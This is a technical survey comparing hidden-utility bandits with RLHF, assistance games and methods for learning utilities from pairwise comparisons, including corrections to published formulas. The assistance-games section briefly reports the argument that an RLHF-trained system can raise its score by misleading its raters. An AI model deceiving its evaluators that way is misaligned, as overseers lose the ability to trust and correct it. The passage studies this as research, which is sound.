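The reward model's logistic loss assumes the same choice rule as a HUB teacher with β = 1. Standard RLHF applies this rule to every rater, so the score gap it learns is the product of the raters' reliability and the true utility gap. If the true gap in the example above were 2 but the raters had β = 0.5, the reward model would learn a gap of 1. At τ = 1, the policy would give the better response only 23% of the time. Careless raters therefore make the policy less likely to give the better response, even with unlimited data. A HUB agent can correct for this because it knows β.

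RLHF normally separates learning from acting. Developers decide how many comparisons to collect and judge the result by the quality of the final policy, so bad responses shown to raters along the way don't count against it. Freedman and colleagues note that standard systems alternate between fitting the reward model and training the policy on a preset schedule, and their tests include a HUB learner with a fixed schedule to represent this practice. A HUB agent earns utility from its first turn and gives some up whenever it asks a question, so it should stop asking once the answers are no longer worth the loss.

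A standard RLHF system also takes its comparisons from whichever rater the developers assign, and often doesn't distinguish between raters. A HUB agent can choose a teacher by reliability and price. But it picks the teacher before it sees the pair of outputs, so it can't choose the expert specifically for hard comparisons.

Another difference is that a language model can compute the probability of any response, whereas a HUB agent has to estimate what each arm produces. The language model multiplies the probabilities of the response's successive words or word fragments, and the drift penalty depends on this calculation. After fifty visits to ICLR, a HUB agent's estimate of the share of Application papers would typically be off by about six percentage points.

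RLHF can change the probability of each response, whereas a HUB agent can only choose among fixed arms. With no drift penalty, an RLHF policy could always give the best response to a prompt, so a perfect ranking of the responses would be enough. The paper recommender has to choose between fixed mixtures, so it also needs the relative sizes of the utility gaps. With a drift penalty, an RLHF system needs to know the gaps too, because their sizes determine how far the policy should move.

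Finally, RLHF works on a much larger scale. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible responses that are twenty fragments long. No system can store a table of their utilities, so a neural network has to generalise from the few that people have compared. Liu and colleagues report that a Llama model with seven billion parameters represents a prompt and response internally as 4,096 numbers. Even if the reward were a weighted sum of those numbers and each weight had only ten possible values, an exact belief would have to cover 10^4096 possible reward functions. Freedman and colleagues can track exact or nearly exact beliefs because their problems have only three outputs.

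### Online and active RLHF

Recent RLHF systems have moved closer to the HUB. In *online* or *iterative* RLHF, developers collect new comparisons on the responses of a partly trained policy, update the reward model and continue training. Freedman and colleagues write that most deployed systems still learn from data collected in advance. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes, however, that iterative RLHF has worked in real systems such as Claude and the Llama series, though their exploration is usually passive because they rely on the policy's randomness to produce new responses. If the policy gives the best response a probability of one in a million, that response probably won't appear in 100,000 samples for anyone to compare with other responses.

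Choosing comparisons actively is an older idea. The best-known early version of RLHF, from 2017, trained several reward models and had people compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This made performance worse on some tasks, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*.

A larger test at Google DeepMind gave much better results. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, their system samples sixteen responses. For any two of them, 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict the chance that one would beat the other, and the system chooses the pair for which these predictions vary most for comparison. If all 100 networks make the same prediction,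 the variance is zero, and the comparison would give no reason to trust one network over another. If half predict 90% and half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the comparison would help to show which half was closer to the truth.

In one of their examples, the prompt is a request for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The system would learn least from comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." and most from comparing "positive" with "Neutral."

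The system updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues compared it with offline RLHF, which collects all its comparisons from the starting model before training begins. They measured how often each trained policy beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched offline RLHF with 200,000. By extending the curves fitted to their results, they project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but a billion is 5,000 times more than they tested offline.

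A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the human raters and also evaluated the final policies. It followed the logistic choice rule exactly. The tenfold saving therefore applies to a single simulated teacher whose errors have the form the learner assumes, as in the HUB tests.

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) add a choice of teacher, selecting each comparison together with the person who will answer it. They give each teacher a separate rationality parameter for each subject, so the same person can be reliable on economics and unreliable on music. They use D-optimal design to find the question and teacher that would most reduce the overall uncertainty in the reward model's parameters. They prove that, with a budget of T answers, the final policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order 1/√T,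 apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many answers. Their theory treats the rationality parameters as known, as a HUB does, but in practice they estimate them from past comparisons.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, divide the work between an AI labeller and people. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label:

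- Where agreement is strong, it keeps the AI's label.
- Where the reward model strongly contradicts the label, it reverses the label without asking anyone.
- People label some of the pairs just before that point, where the AI is often wrong but the correct answer is less clear.

A new reward model then learns from the people's labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats.

Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts. On HH-RLHF, accuracy in predicting the preferred response rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labelled 7%. Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's responses with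 those of its starting model. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on these labels won 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels and 49.2% for one trained entirely on AI labels. The improvement in accuracy depended on the human labels, since five rounds without new ones raised it only from 75.0% to 75.7% in a separate test on HH-RLHF.

Cercola and colleagues work on the remaining difference, which is that a HUB agent has exact beliefs while an ordinary reward model has only a single best estimate. They train the reward model as usual, then fit a normal distribution around the weights of its final layer (a Laplace approximation). This takes little compute because the final layer in their language model has only about 512 weights. They use the resulting uncertainty to choose comparisons. Freedman and colleagues had suggested extending the HUB to neural reward models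 with Laplace approximations or with ensembles, such as the 100 networks of Asghari and colleagues, and both already exist in RLHF.

The table sets these systems beside the published HUB.

| | Counts earnings while learning | Chooses who answers | Chooses the comparison | Decides whether to ask | What it keeps about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUB | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Exact or near-exact belief |
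| Asghari and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Ensemble of 100 networks |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Estimate and a measure of its precision |
| Xu and colleagues | No | AI or human | Yes | No | Single estimate |
| Cercola and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Normal distribution over the last layer |

All four RLHF systems choose their comparisons more carefully than the published HUB, which picks them at random. But none decides whether another comparison is worth requesting. Asghari and colleagues request one on every prompt, and the other three systems request a number fixed in advance.

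Some theoretical work is less rigid. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing online methods for needing a person's answer in every round, and develops algorithms that ask less often. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) measures regret during learning, so early mistakes count, and allows for several imperfect sources of feedback. Query costs aren't unique to the HUB, since Cercola and colleagues cite work from 2018 onwards that includes them in the reward. The HUB is distinctive because it combines the choice of teacher, the query cost and the utility lost by asking in one decision problem.

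### Assistance games

The HUB also belongs to a family of problems that some researchers have proposed as an alternative to RLHF. In an *assistance game*, a human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 as the hidden-goal problem and in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the players' joint objective as

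J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ) ],

where s_t is the state of the environment on turn t, h_t and a_t are the human's and the machine's actions, and θ is the goal that only the human knows.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes a bad incentive in RLHF. An RLHF system is trained to produce responses that its raters approve of, so it can get a higher score by misleading them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true goal, so creating a false impression earns nothing in itself. The same is true in a HUB, where the agent earns only 2 for each banana even if a taste-tester wrongly prefers bananas.

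Freedman and colleagues describe a HUB as an assistance game with several teachers who can act only when the agent asks them a question. Each teacher answers by a fixed rule, which makes the problem much easier. In a general assistance game, the human can choose actions that teach the agent, and the agent can interpret them as lessons, so each player's best strategy depends on the other's.

Freedman and colleagues explain the difference in terms of complexity classes. Assistance games are decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, in which several agents with different information must coordinate. In general, no algorithm can solve these exactly in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When the teachers' behaviour is fixed, a HUB becomes an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent plans without observing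 the full state.

This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because assistance games are a special case. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that an assistance game can also be reduced to a POMDP over the machine's belief about the goal. But the simplest reduction has to plan what the human would do under every possible goal. With two human actions and 100 possible goals, a single turn has 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A later method is exponentially faster, but still too slow to plan while the machine is working with a person. A HUB planner avoids this problem because the logistic rule specifies how the teacher would answer under each utility function. Its POMDP is still usually too hard to solve exactly, so Freedman and colleagues use an approximate planner.

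Planning for both players can still be hard when an approximate solution is enough. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version and gives efficient algorithms that approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible performance. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

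The fixed teacher makes a HUB easier to solve, but it leaves out useful things a teacher could do. The taste-tester can't interrupt when they see the agent using the banana machine all day, and can't choose an especially informative pair of fruits to compare.

Holding the human's behaviour fixed can make even very large assistance games manageable. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the block-building game Minecraft, where a machine helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. They trained a model of how people build and then looked for the machine's best response to it, which again means solving a POMDP. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses neural networks to predict the human's actions and the rewards, and searches ahead through possible moves.

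In tests on new houses, the simulated human working alone completed 70.8% of the house using 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero's help, it completed 79.8% using 158. A version trained with PPO and no added aids gave almost no help, and the simulated human completed 71.6% using 203 actions. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of actions that real people needed. So a machine can plan under a hidden goal without keeping exact beliefs over a small set of goals. But AssistanceZero learns by watching someone who is building anyway, so it doesn't have to use a turn to get each piece of information.

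### When the human is still learning

A HUB teacher may make mistakes, but always answers from a fixed set of utilities. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a person who doesn't yet know which options are good. In each round the person suggests an arm, the machine pulls that arm or another, and the person sees the reward. The machine never sees the rewards and has to infer them from the suggestions, while the arms it pulls determine what the person can learn.

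If the human already knows which arm is best and suggests it more often than any other, the machine's task is easy. It can pull whichever arm the human has suggested most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret then stays below

Σ (μ\* − μ_i) / (√f\* − √f_i)²,

however long the game lasts. The sum covers every arm except the best, μ\* and μ_i are the expected rewards of the best arm and of arm i, and f\* and f_i are how often the human suggests them. With two arms and a human who suggests the better one 80% of the time, the limit is five times the difference between the arms. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically.

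The same strategy can fail with a human who is still learning. Suppose one arm has a known value and the other is better on average but gives a poor reward the first time. A human who always suggests the arm that looks best so far will return to the known arm. If the machine follows the majority of past suggestions, the two can settle on the worse arm forever because neither tries the better one again. The machine therefore has to explore on the human's behalf. If it keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and the human most often suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far, the pair will eventually pull the best arm almost all the time. In the strategies that Chan and colleagues computed, the machine tended to explore first, then watch the human's suggestions, then use what it had learned.

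If the taste-tester had never eaten a banana, an agent might need to give them a few before asking its question. A HUB agent has no reason to explore in this way, because its pulls never change what a teacher knows.

Chan and colleagues also found that the human who learns best alone isn't always the easiest to help. Suppose a person suggests the same arm again after a reward of 1 and switches to another after a reward of 0. Someone who follows this strategy alone keeps returning to bad arms, so their regret grows in proportion to time. But a machine can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion, so it can run an ordinary bandit algorithm and match the lowest regret possible for an agent that sees the rewards itself.

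## Turning comparisons into utilities

A hidden-utility bandit (HUB) has only a few outputs, so its agent can calculate their utilities directly from how often a teacher prefers one to another, instead of fitting a neural network to people's comparisons as an RLHF system does. If a teacher picks apples over bananas 95% of the time, the utility gap must be larger than if the same teacher picks apples 60% of the time.

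### The naive algorithm

The simplest method explores at random, estimates everything once and then sticks to one arm. Freedman and colleagues call it naive HUB inference and use it as a baseline for their own planner. The designer decides in advance how many turns T to spend exploring and which teacher's answers to rely on. The algorithm then works like this:

1. On each of the first T turns, toss a fair coin. On heads, pull an arm chosen uniformly at random and record the output. On tails, query a teacher chosen uniformly at random and record the pair and the answer.
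2. For each arm, estimate the chance of each output as its share of that arm's pulls.
3. For each pair of outputs, calculate P̂, the share of the chosen teacher's answers that favoured i over j, and convert it into an estimated gap: Δ = −(1/β) ln(1/P̂ − 1).
4. Find the pair with the largest gap. The loser is the worst output. Give it the lowest allowed utility, u_min, and place every other output above it according to its gap from the worst.
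5. Work out the expected utility of each arm from these estimates, and pull the arm that looks best on every remaining turn.

The formula in step 3 is the teacher's choice rule solved for the gap. Since P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), 1/P − 1 = exp(−βΔ), and taking logarithms and dividing by −β gives Δ. The estimated gap is 0 if the teacher prefers each output half the time, and 1 if a teacher with β = 1 prefers one output 73% of the time.

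The printed algorithm queries every teacher in step 1 but uses only one teacher's answers in step 3, so with three teachers it wastes two-thirds of its queries. But Freedman and colleagues write that in their tests, the agent queries only the chosen teacher.

### A worked example

Suppose the paper recommender has a single professor with β = 0.5 and explores for 600 days. For simplicity, assume it recommends each conference 100 times and asks about each pair of paper types 100 times.

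| Comparison | True gap | Expected share of wins | Observed wins | Estimated gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application over Benchmark | 3 | 81.8% | 82 of 100 | 3.03 | 0.52 |
| Benchmark over Theory | 4 | 88.1% | 88 of 100 | 3.98 | 0.62 |
| Application over Theory | 7 | 97.1% | 97 of 100 | 6.95 | 1.19 |

The largest estimated gap is between Application and Theory papers, so Theory papers are the worst and get a utility of 1. Adding the estimated gaps to this gives Benchmark papers a utility of 4.98 and Application papers 7.95. If 79 of the 100 ICLR papers were Application papers and the rest were Theory papers, the estimate for ICLR is (0.79 × 7.95) + (0.21 × 1) = 6.49. With 22 Application and 78 Benchmark papers, the estimate for ICML is 5.64. AAAI's estimate is much lower, so from day 601 the system recommends ICLR, which is correct.

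It has given up a lot for this. The student got no paper on 300 of the 600 days, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the days after 600 carry only 0.2% of the total weight. An agent that discounts this heavily has to stop exploring much sooner and accept much rougher estimates.

The last column of the table uses a standard approximation, 1 / (β√(nP(1 − P))), where n is the number of answers. The error is largest for the widest gap because the estimate then depends on a few mistakes by the professor. If the professor had picked the Application paper 99 times instead of 97, the estimated gap would have been 9.19. About one time in twenty, all 100 answers would favour the Application paper, and the formula would return an infinite gap.

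Step 4 makes this worse by measuring every output against the worst one. The choice between ICLR and ICML depends mainly on the gap between Application and Benchmark papers. The algorithm calculates that gap by subtracting one estimated gap from another (6.95 − 3.98), which gives a typical error of about 1.34. The professor also compared the two types directly, and those answers give an estimate with a typical error of 0.52, but the algorithm uses them only to look for the largest gap. It would need nearly seven times as many questions to get the same accuracy by subtraction. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem by choosing the utilities that make all the recorded answers most probable. Updating a belief by Bayes' rule also uses every answer.

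### Convergence, and an error in the rescaling

Freedman and colleagues state that the naive algorithm's estimates approach the true utilities and arm distributions as T grows. They argue that each arm's number of pulls grows without limit, so its observed mix of outputs approaches the true mix. The share of answers favouring each output likewise approaches its true probability. Because the inversion formula is continuous, the estimated gaps approach the true gaps.

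This requires the chosen teacher's β to be positive and finite, and the query profile to keep producing the pairs that include the worst output. The theorem formally covers Professor 3, but he almost never makes a mistake, and until he makes one the estimated gap is infinite. With Professor 2, whose β is 0.01, the typical error in the estimated gap after n answers about a pair is about 200/√n. After a hundred answers the error is still about 20, although the relevance scores differ by at most 7. The naive algorithm relies on Professor 2 in the published tests.

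The gaps converge, but the utilities do not always follow, because the printed version of step 4 contains a mistake. Freedman and colleagues give the utility of each output i as

Û(i) = [u_max / (u_max − u_min)] × Δ_iy + u_min,

where y is the worst output and Δ_iy is the gap between i and y. Suppose the outputs span the whole allowed range, so that the best one is worth u_max. Its gap from the worst is then u_max − u_min, and the formula returns u_max + u_min. This is right only if u_min is 0. In the paper example, even perfect gaps would give Application papers a utility of 9 instead of 8 and Benchmark papers 5.57 instead of 5.

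When the agent knows β, the gaps are already in the right units and need no rescaling:

Û(i) = Δ_iy + u_min.

If it doesn't know β but does know that the outputs span the range, it can write x for the best output and use

Û(i) = (u_max − u_min) × Δ_iy / Δ_xy + u_min.

The mistake rarely changes what the naive algorithm does. It multiplies every difference between utilities by the same factor, so the same arm still looks best as long as u_max is positive. But if all utilities lay between −10 and −2, the factor would be −0.25 and the outputs would be in reverse order. The error also matters when measuring the accuracy of the utilities themselves, as Freedman and colleagues do in their tests. If their code contains the printed formula, the naive algorithm will look less accurate than it should.

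### What comparisons cannot reveal

Even unlimited answers leave some things undetermined. One of them is the zero of utility, because the answers depend only on the gaps.

In ordinary RLHF this does no harm. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that comparisons by a Boltzmann-rational person determine the total reward of each sequence of events up to an additive constant, and that the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Every policy collects it there, but in a HUB the agent collects it only when it pulls an arm, not when it asks a question. In the original example, where apples are worth 8 and bananas 2, asking is better than choosing at random by 16 over ten turns. If apples were worth 108 and bananas 102, the taste-tester would give exactly the same answers, but the agent that asks would earn 966 and the agent that chooses at random would expect 1,050.

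The agent therefore has to get the zero from somewhere else. The naive algorithm gets it by assuming that the worst output is worth exactly u_min, but a different kind of question could also supply it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) let a person compare a piece of behaviour with an empty one, which has a reward of 0, and prove that such comparisons leave no constant undetermined. The equivalent in the fruit example would be asking the taste-tester to choose between a banana and no fruit.

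The missing zero also limits a result by Barnett and colleagues. They prove that a Bayesian learner's belief converges to the true utilities when the teachers have positive, finite β. On average, each answer shifts the belief away from a wrong hypothesis by an amount that depends on how much its predictions differ from those of the true one. Suppose Application papers are worth 8, and a professor with β = 1 compares them with Benchmark papers. Each answer then multiplies the odds that Application papers are worth 8 rather than 6 by a typical factor of about 1.19, so the odds grow without limit. With a random or perfectly rational professor, both hypotheses predict the same answers, so the belief doesn't change.

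Their proof treats the shift as positive for every wrong hypothesis, but the shift is zero for a hypothesis that adds the same constant to every true utility. This doesn't affect their test, where a restaurant's value is a weighted sum of its cleanliness, spiciness and suitability for vegans, because no change in those weights adds the same amount to every restaurant's value. When each output has its own separate utility, as in a HUB, the belief can converge only on the differences between utilities.

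Comparisons also don't determine the scale of utility unless the agent knows β. A professor with β = 1 and relevance scores of 8, 5 and 1 gives the same answers as one with β = 2 and scores of 4, 2.5 and 0.5. An arm is a lottery over outputs, and Skalse and colleagues recall von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that the only changes to utilities that preserve preferences between lotteries are adding a constant to all of them and multiplying them all by a positive number. An agent can therefore rank any set of arms without knowing the scale. It needs the scale when a teacher charges a fee, because a fee of 1 matters less if the utilities are 8, 5 and 1 than if they are half that size.

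A teacher who never errs reveals only the order of the outputs, which isn't enough to choose between ICLR and ICML. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a simpler example, a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. An error-free judge prefers winning to losing whether the prize is 5 or 50, but on average the gamble loses 2.5 if the prize is 5 and gains 20 if it is 50.

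Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than noiseless ones, but they add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. For example, if a teacher made mistakes 10% of the time on every pair, however large the gap in utility, we could not estimate the gaps from how often the teacher made mistakes.

### Estimating a teacher's reliability

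When the agent doesn't know β, Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it. Take a pair in which output j is better than output i, and let P be the probability that a teacher wrongly prefers i. The choice rule then gives

ln(1/P − 1) = β × (U(j) − U(i)).

The agent can estimate the left side from the teacher's answers. It doesn't know the gap on the right, but the gap is the same for every teacher who compares that pair, so it cancels when the agent divides one teacher's left side by another's. If one taste-tester wrongly prefers the banana 20% of the time and another 40%, the left sides are 1.39 and 0.41, so the first tester's β is about 3.4 times the second's. If the agent knows that the gap is 6, it can divide each left side by 6 to get the β values themselves, 0.23 and 0.07.

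The teachers have to compare the same pair, because a teacher given an easier pair would look more reliable. Relative values of β are enough to combine the answers of several teachers, using the difference in utility between the two items in the shared pair as the unit, but they leave the overall scale unknown. Alternatively, the agent can include each β in its belief, though Freedman and colleagues point out that this makes the planning problem larger.

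They tested the procedure on two simulated teachers, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 1. An agent acted at random for 1,000 turns, estimated both β values and rescaled them so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, and they describe the estimates as accurate.

That figure makes the method look more accurate than it is. Whenever the better teacher gets the larger estimate, the rescaling sets that estimate to exactly 1, its true value, so all the error falls on the other teacher. If the average covers both teachers, the typical error for the weaker one is about 0.35, or 35 times its true β. The test suggests that the method can tell a fairly reliable teacher from a nearly random one, but it doesn't show that the method can measure a small β.

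Freedman and colleagues also use the formula to set β in their second test problem, where the teachers are three kinds of COVID-19 test. They treat a test's sensitivity, the share of infections it detects, as its chance of correctly ranking a healthy patient above an infected one. The reported values of β are 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a laboratory RT-PCR test. With a utility gap of 1, these correspond to accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%. But the utilities in this problem run from 0.5 to 8, so the gap can reach 7.5. At that gap, the survey would be right 94% of the time and the antigen test 99.995% of the time, and the RT-PCR test would make about five mistakes in a billion. The published values appear to leave out the division by the gap. If so, the simulated tests are far more reliable than the real ones.

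### The published limits on the number of queries

The convergence theorem doesn't specify how many queries are enough. Freedman and colleagues give two bounds. Both use p, the lowest accuracy of any teacher on any pair, and κ, the confidence the agent wants. The first is an upper limit on the number of queries t needed to learn the utilities:

t ≤ r(1 − p) / (pκ),

where r is the number of correct answers required. They give no formula for r, but suggest estimating it from experiments.

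As printed, the limit on queries falls as the required confidence rises. With r = 20 and p = 0.8, it is 10 queries at 50% confidence and about 5 at 95%, but 5 queries cannot yield 20 correct answers.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches t to its average divided by t. The bound therefore makes sense if κ is the allowed probability of failure. A second problem is that r(1 − p)/p is the average number of wrong answers before the r-th correct one, so it leaves out the correct answers themselves. With both corrections, the agent will have its r correct answers within

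r + r(1 − p) / (pκ)

queries, except with probability κ. In the example, with a 5% chance of failure, this is 20 + 100 = 120. An exact calculation gives 29, so the corrected bound is valid but loose.

The second bound is a lower limit on the number of queries needed to get at least one correct answer about every pair of N outputs:

t ≥ ln(κ/p) × N(N − 1) / (2 ln(1 − p)).

The proof divides an inequality by ln(1 − p), which is negative, without reversing its direction. Whenever κ is larger than p, the right side is negative, so any number of queries satisfies the bound. At p = 0.8 and κ = 0.95 with three outputs, the bound requires at least −0.3 queries. The chance of at least one correct answer in t attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^t, so for one pair the requirement should be t ≥ ln(1 − κ) / ln(1 − p). In this example, that gives t ≥ 1.86, or two queries.

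Freedman and colleagues write that the bounds are informative when p is above 0.5, which they say holds if at least one teacher has a positive β and at least one pair differs in utility. But p is a minimum over all teachers and pairs, so a single random teacher, such as Professor 1, brings it down to 0.5.

A more basic problem is that both bounds count correct answers, which the agent can't recognise. After one answer for each fruit, the agent must have received a correct answer, but it doesn't know which one.

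### How many answers settle the order

A bound the agent can use has to depend on the answers it sees. The simplest approach is to ask about the same pair n times and believe the majority. If each answer is correct with probability P, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the majority is wrong to exp(−2n(P − ½)²). To keep this chance below δ, the agent needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(P − ½)²).

The table applies this to a gap of 3, with δ = 0.05. The inequality overestimates how many answers are needed, so the last column gives the number that would actually be enough.

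| Rationality β | Accuracy of one answer | Answers sufficient by the bound | Answers actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 271 | About 120 |
| 0.01 | 50.75% | About 26,600 | About 12,000 |

When βΔ is small, P − ½ is close to βΔ/4, so the bound is roughly 8 ln(1/δ) / (βΔ)². Halving either the gap or the teacher's β therefore quadruples the number of answers. Increasing the confidence adds far fewer answers. To be 95% sure of the order of all three pairs of paper types, the agent can allow each pair a third of the 5% risk, which adds about 37% to the number of answers per pair.

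No other method can improve much on this when the teacher is unreliable. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) studies algorithms that don't know the gap in advance. Writing h for P − ½, it proves that ordering two items with a failure probability of δ takes at least on the order of

(1/h²) × [ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/h)]

comparisons. The first term has the same form as the majority-vote bound. The second is an extra cost for not knowing how close the items are, and it is small. For Professor 2 and a gap of 3, ln ln(1/h) is about 1.6.

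These calculations assume, as a HUB does, that everyone who answers has the same utilities. When people differ, a majority can favour the option with the lower average utility. Suppose two of three taste-testers prefer bananas by 1.5 and the third prefers apples by 4, all with β = 1. Apples are better on average, but a randomly chosen tester picks the apple only 45% of the time. Asking the same tester repeatedly helps because it shows how strong that tester's preference is. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that if the average utilities may differ by as little as ε, the number of repeated comparisons must grow at least in proportion to ln(1/ε).

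### How many answers settle the utilities

Estimating the size of a utility gap usually takes far more answers than finding its sign. One answer from a professor with β = 1 is enough to order Application and Benchmark papers with 95% confidence, but estimating their utility gap of 3 to within 1 at the same confidence takes roughly 85 answers. With Professor 2, that estimate takes about 154,000.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study the whole set of utilities at once. They assume that the learner knows β and that the utilities lie in a bounded range, and they fix the missing zero by making the utilities sum to 0. If the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the smallest worst-case total squared error that any method can guarantee with n comparisons of N outputs is of order

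N² / (β²n).

Maximum likelihood achieves this. The earlier method in *Rank Centrality* (2012) comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate. Dividing by N and taking the square root gives a typical error per output of about √(N/n)/β. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to the number of outputs, even though the number of pairs grows quadratically. An answer about one pair also helps place both outputs relative to all the others.

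Accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of outputs, no amount of data is enough to place one group relative to the other. Comparing every output with a single central one works as well as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. Comparing each output only with its neighbours in a long chain is worse, because errors build up along the chain. The worst-case total error is at least of order N³/n. A HUB whose query profile produced only neighbouring pairs would learn more slowly than one with random pairs.

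Shah and colleagues also compare asking people to choose between two options with asking them for numerical scores. The error falls at the same rate with both methods, even though a score seems to carry much more information than a choice. The better method therefore depends on how noisy people's scores are compared with their choices.

All these rates leave out a factor that depends on β times the range of the utilities. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is infinite if the range is unbounded, for the same reason that the naive algorithm can return an infinite gap. Their upper bound grows very quickly with the range, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) shows that it is too pessimistic when utilities are drawn from a normal distribution, so that their range grows slowly with the number of outputs N. For the total error to vanish as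 N grows, the earlier bound requires more than exp(8√(ln N)) × ln N comparisons of each pair, while the newer result requires only slightly more than (ln N)^(5/2), for suitable sets of pairs. For 100 outputs, ignoring constants, these are about 130 million and 46 comparisons per pair.

An agent that can use earlier answers to choose its next pair can do better still. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) uses the same choice model but allows people to choose from any number of options. Adaptive comparisons can predict the choice probabilities for every possible set of options to within ε using on the order of N ln N / ε² queries, whereas any method that fixes its pairs in advance needs at least on the order of N² ln N / ε². For 20 outputs the difference is a factor of about 20. Asking about larger sets of options wouldn't reduce the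 order of either number.

Their adaptive algorithm first sorts the outputs roughly, then groups those with similar utilities and compares each one with the centre of its group. A few more comparisons link the centres. The algorithm therefore avoids most comparisons between very unequal outputs, whose results are predictable. The proof that choosing pairs in advance is worse uses an extreme case where the outputs form N/2 closely matched pairs, each far better than the one before. Only comparisons within a matched pair are useful, and a random query picks such a pair with probability 1/(N − 1), a weakness shared by the HUB's random query profile.

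However, Chierichetti and colleagues judge an estimate by how well it predicts choices. When the teacher is very reliable, predicting choices is easier than learning utilities. An estimate could predict Professor 3's answers almost perfectly and still lead the recommender to the wrong conference.

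## What the agent maximises, and when a question is worth a turn

An agent in a hidden-utility bandit (HUB) needs accurate utilities only to help it choose an arm, and a better choice has to make up for the turns it used to question the teacher. Researchers have also set other goals for agents that face hidden utilities, such as finding the best arm within a fixed budget. An agent can do well on one of these goals and badly on another.

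### Four objectives

| Objective | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| High discounted earnings | E[Σ γ^t u_t] | Asking early, and only when the answer is worth more than it costs |
| Low cumulative regret | E[Σ (μ\* − u_t)] over T turns | The same, but late turns count as much as early ones |
| Low simple regret | μ\* − μ_J | Using the whole budget to find the best arm, whatever the agent loses on the way |
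| Low utility error | (1/N) Σ (Û(i) − U(i))² | Learning about every output, even those that don't affect the choice of arm |

The agent receives u_t on turn t, which is U(i) for a pull and −f for a query. μ\* is the expected utility of the best arm, J is the arm the agent names when it has finished exploring, and Û(i) is the agent's estimate of the utility of output i.

A HUB agent maximises discounted earnings. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) uses cumulative regret for a related problem, in which the agent pulls an arm on every turn but sees the reward only if it asks to see it, which adds c to the regret. The regret is E[Σ (μ\* − R_t + cQ_t)], where R_t is the reward and Q_t is 1 on turns when the agent asks and 0 otherwise.

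Simple regret suits problems with a separate testing phase. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent separate budgets for pulls and queries, and its algorithm, MCBUL, decides when to use each. Pulling a poor arm only uses up part of the budget, as long as the agent names the best arm at the end. In *IMO3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the agent can ask a system designer a fixed number of questions, and only the quality of its final policy counts.

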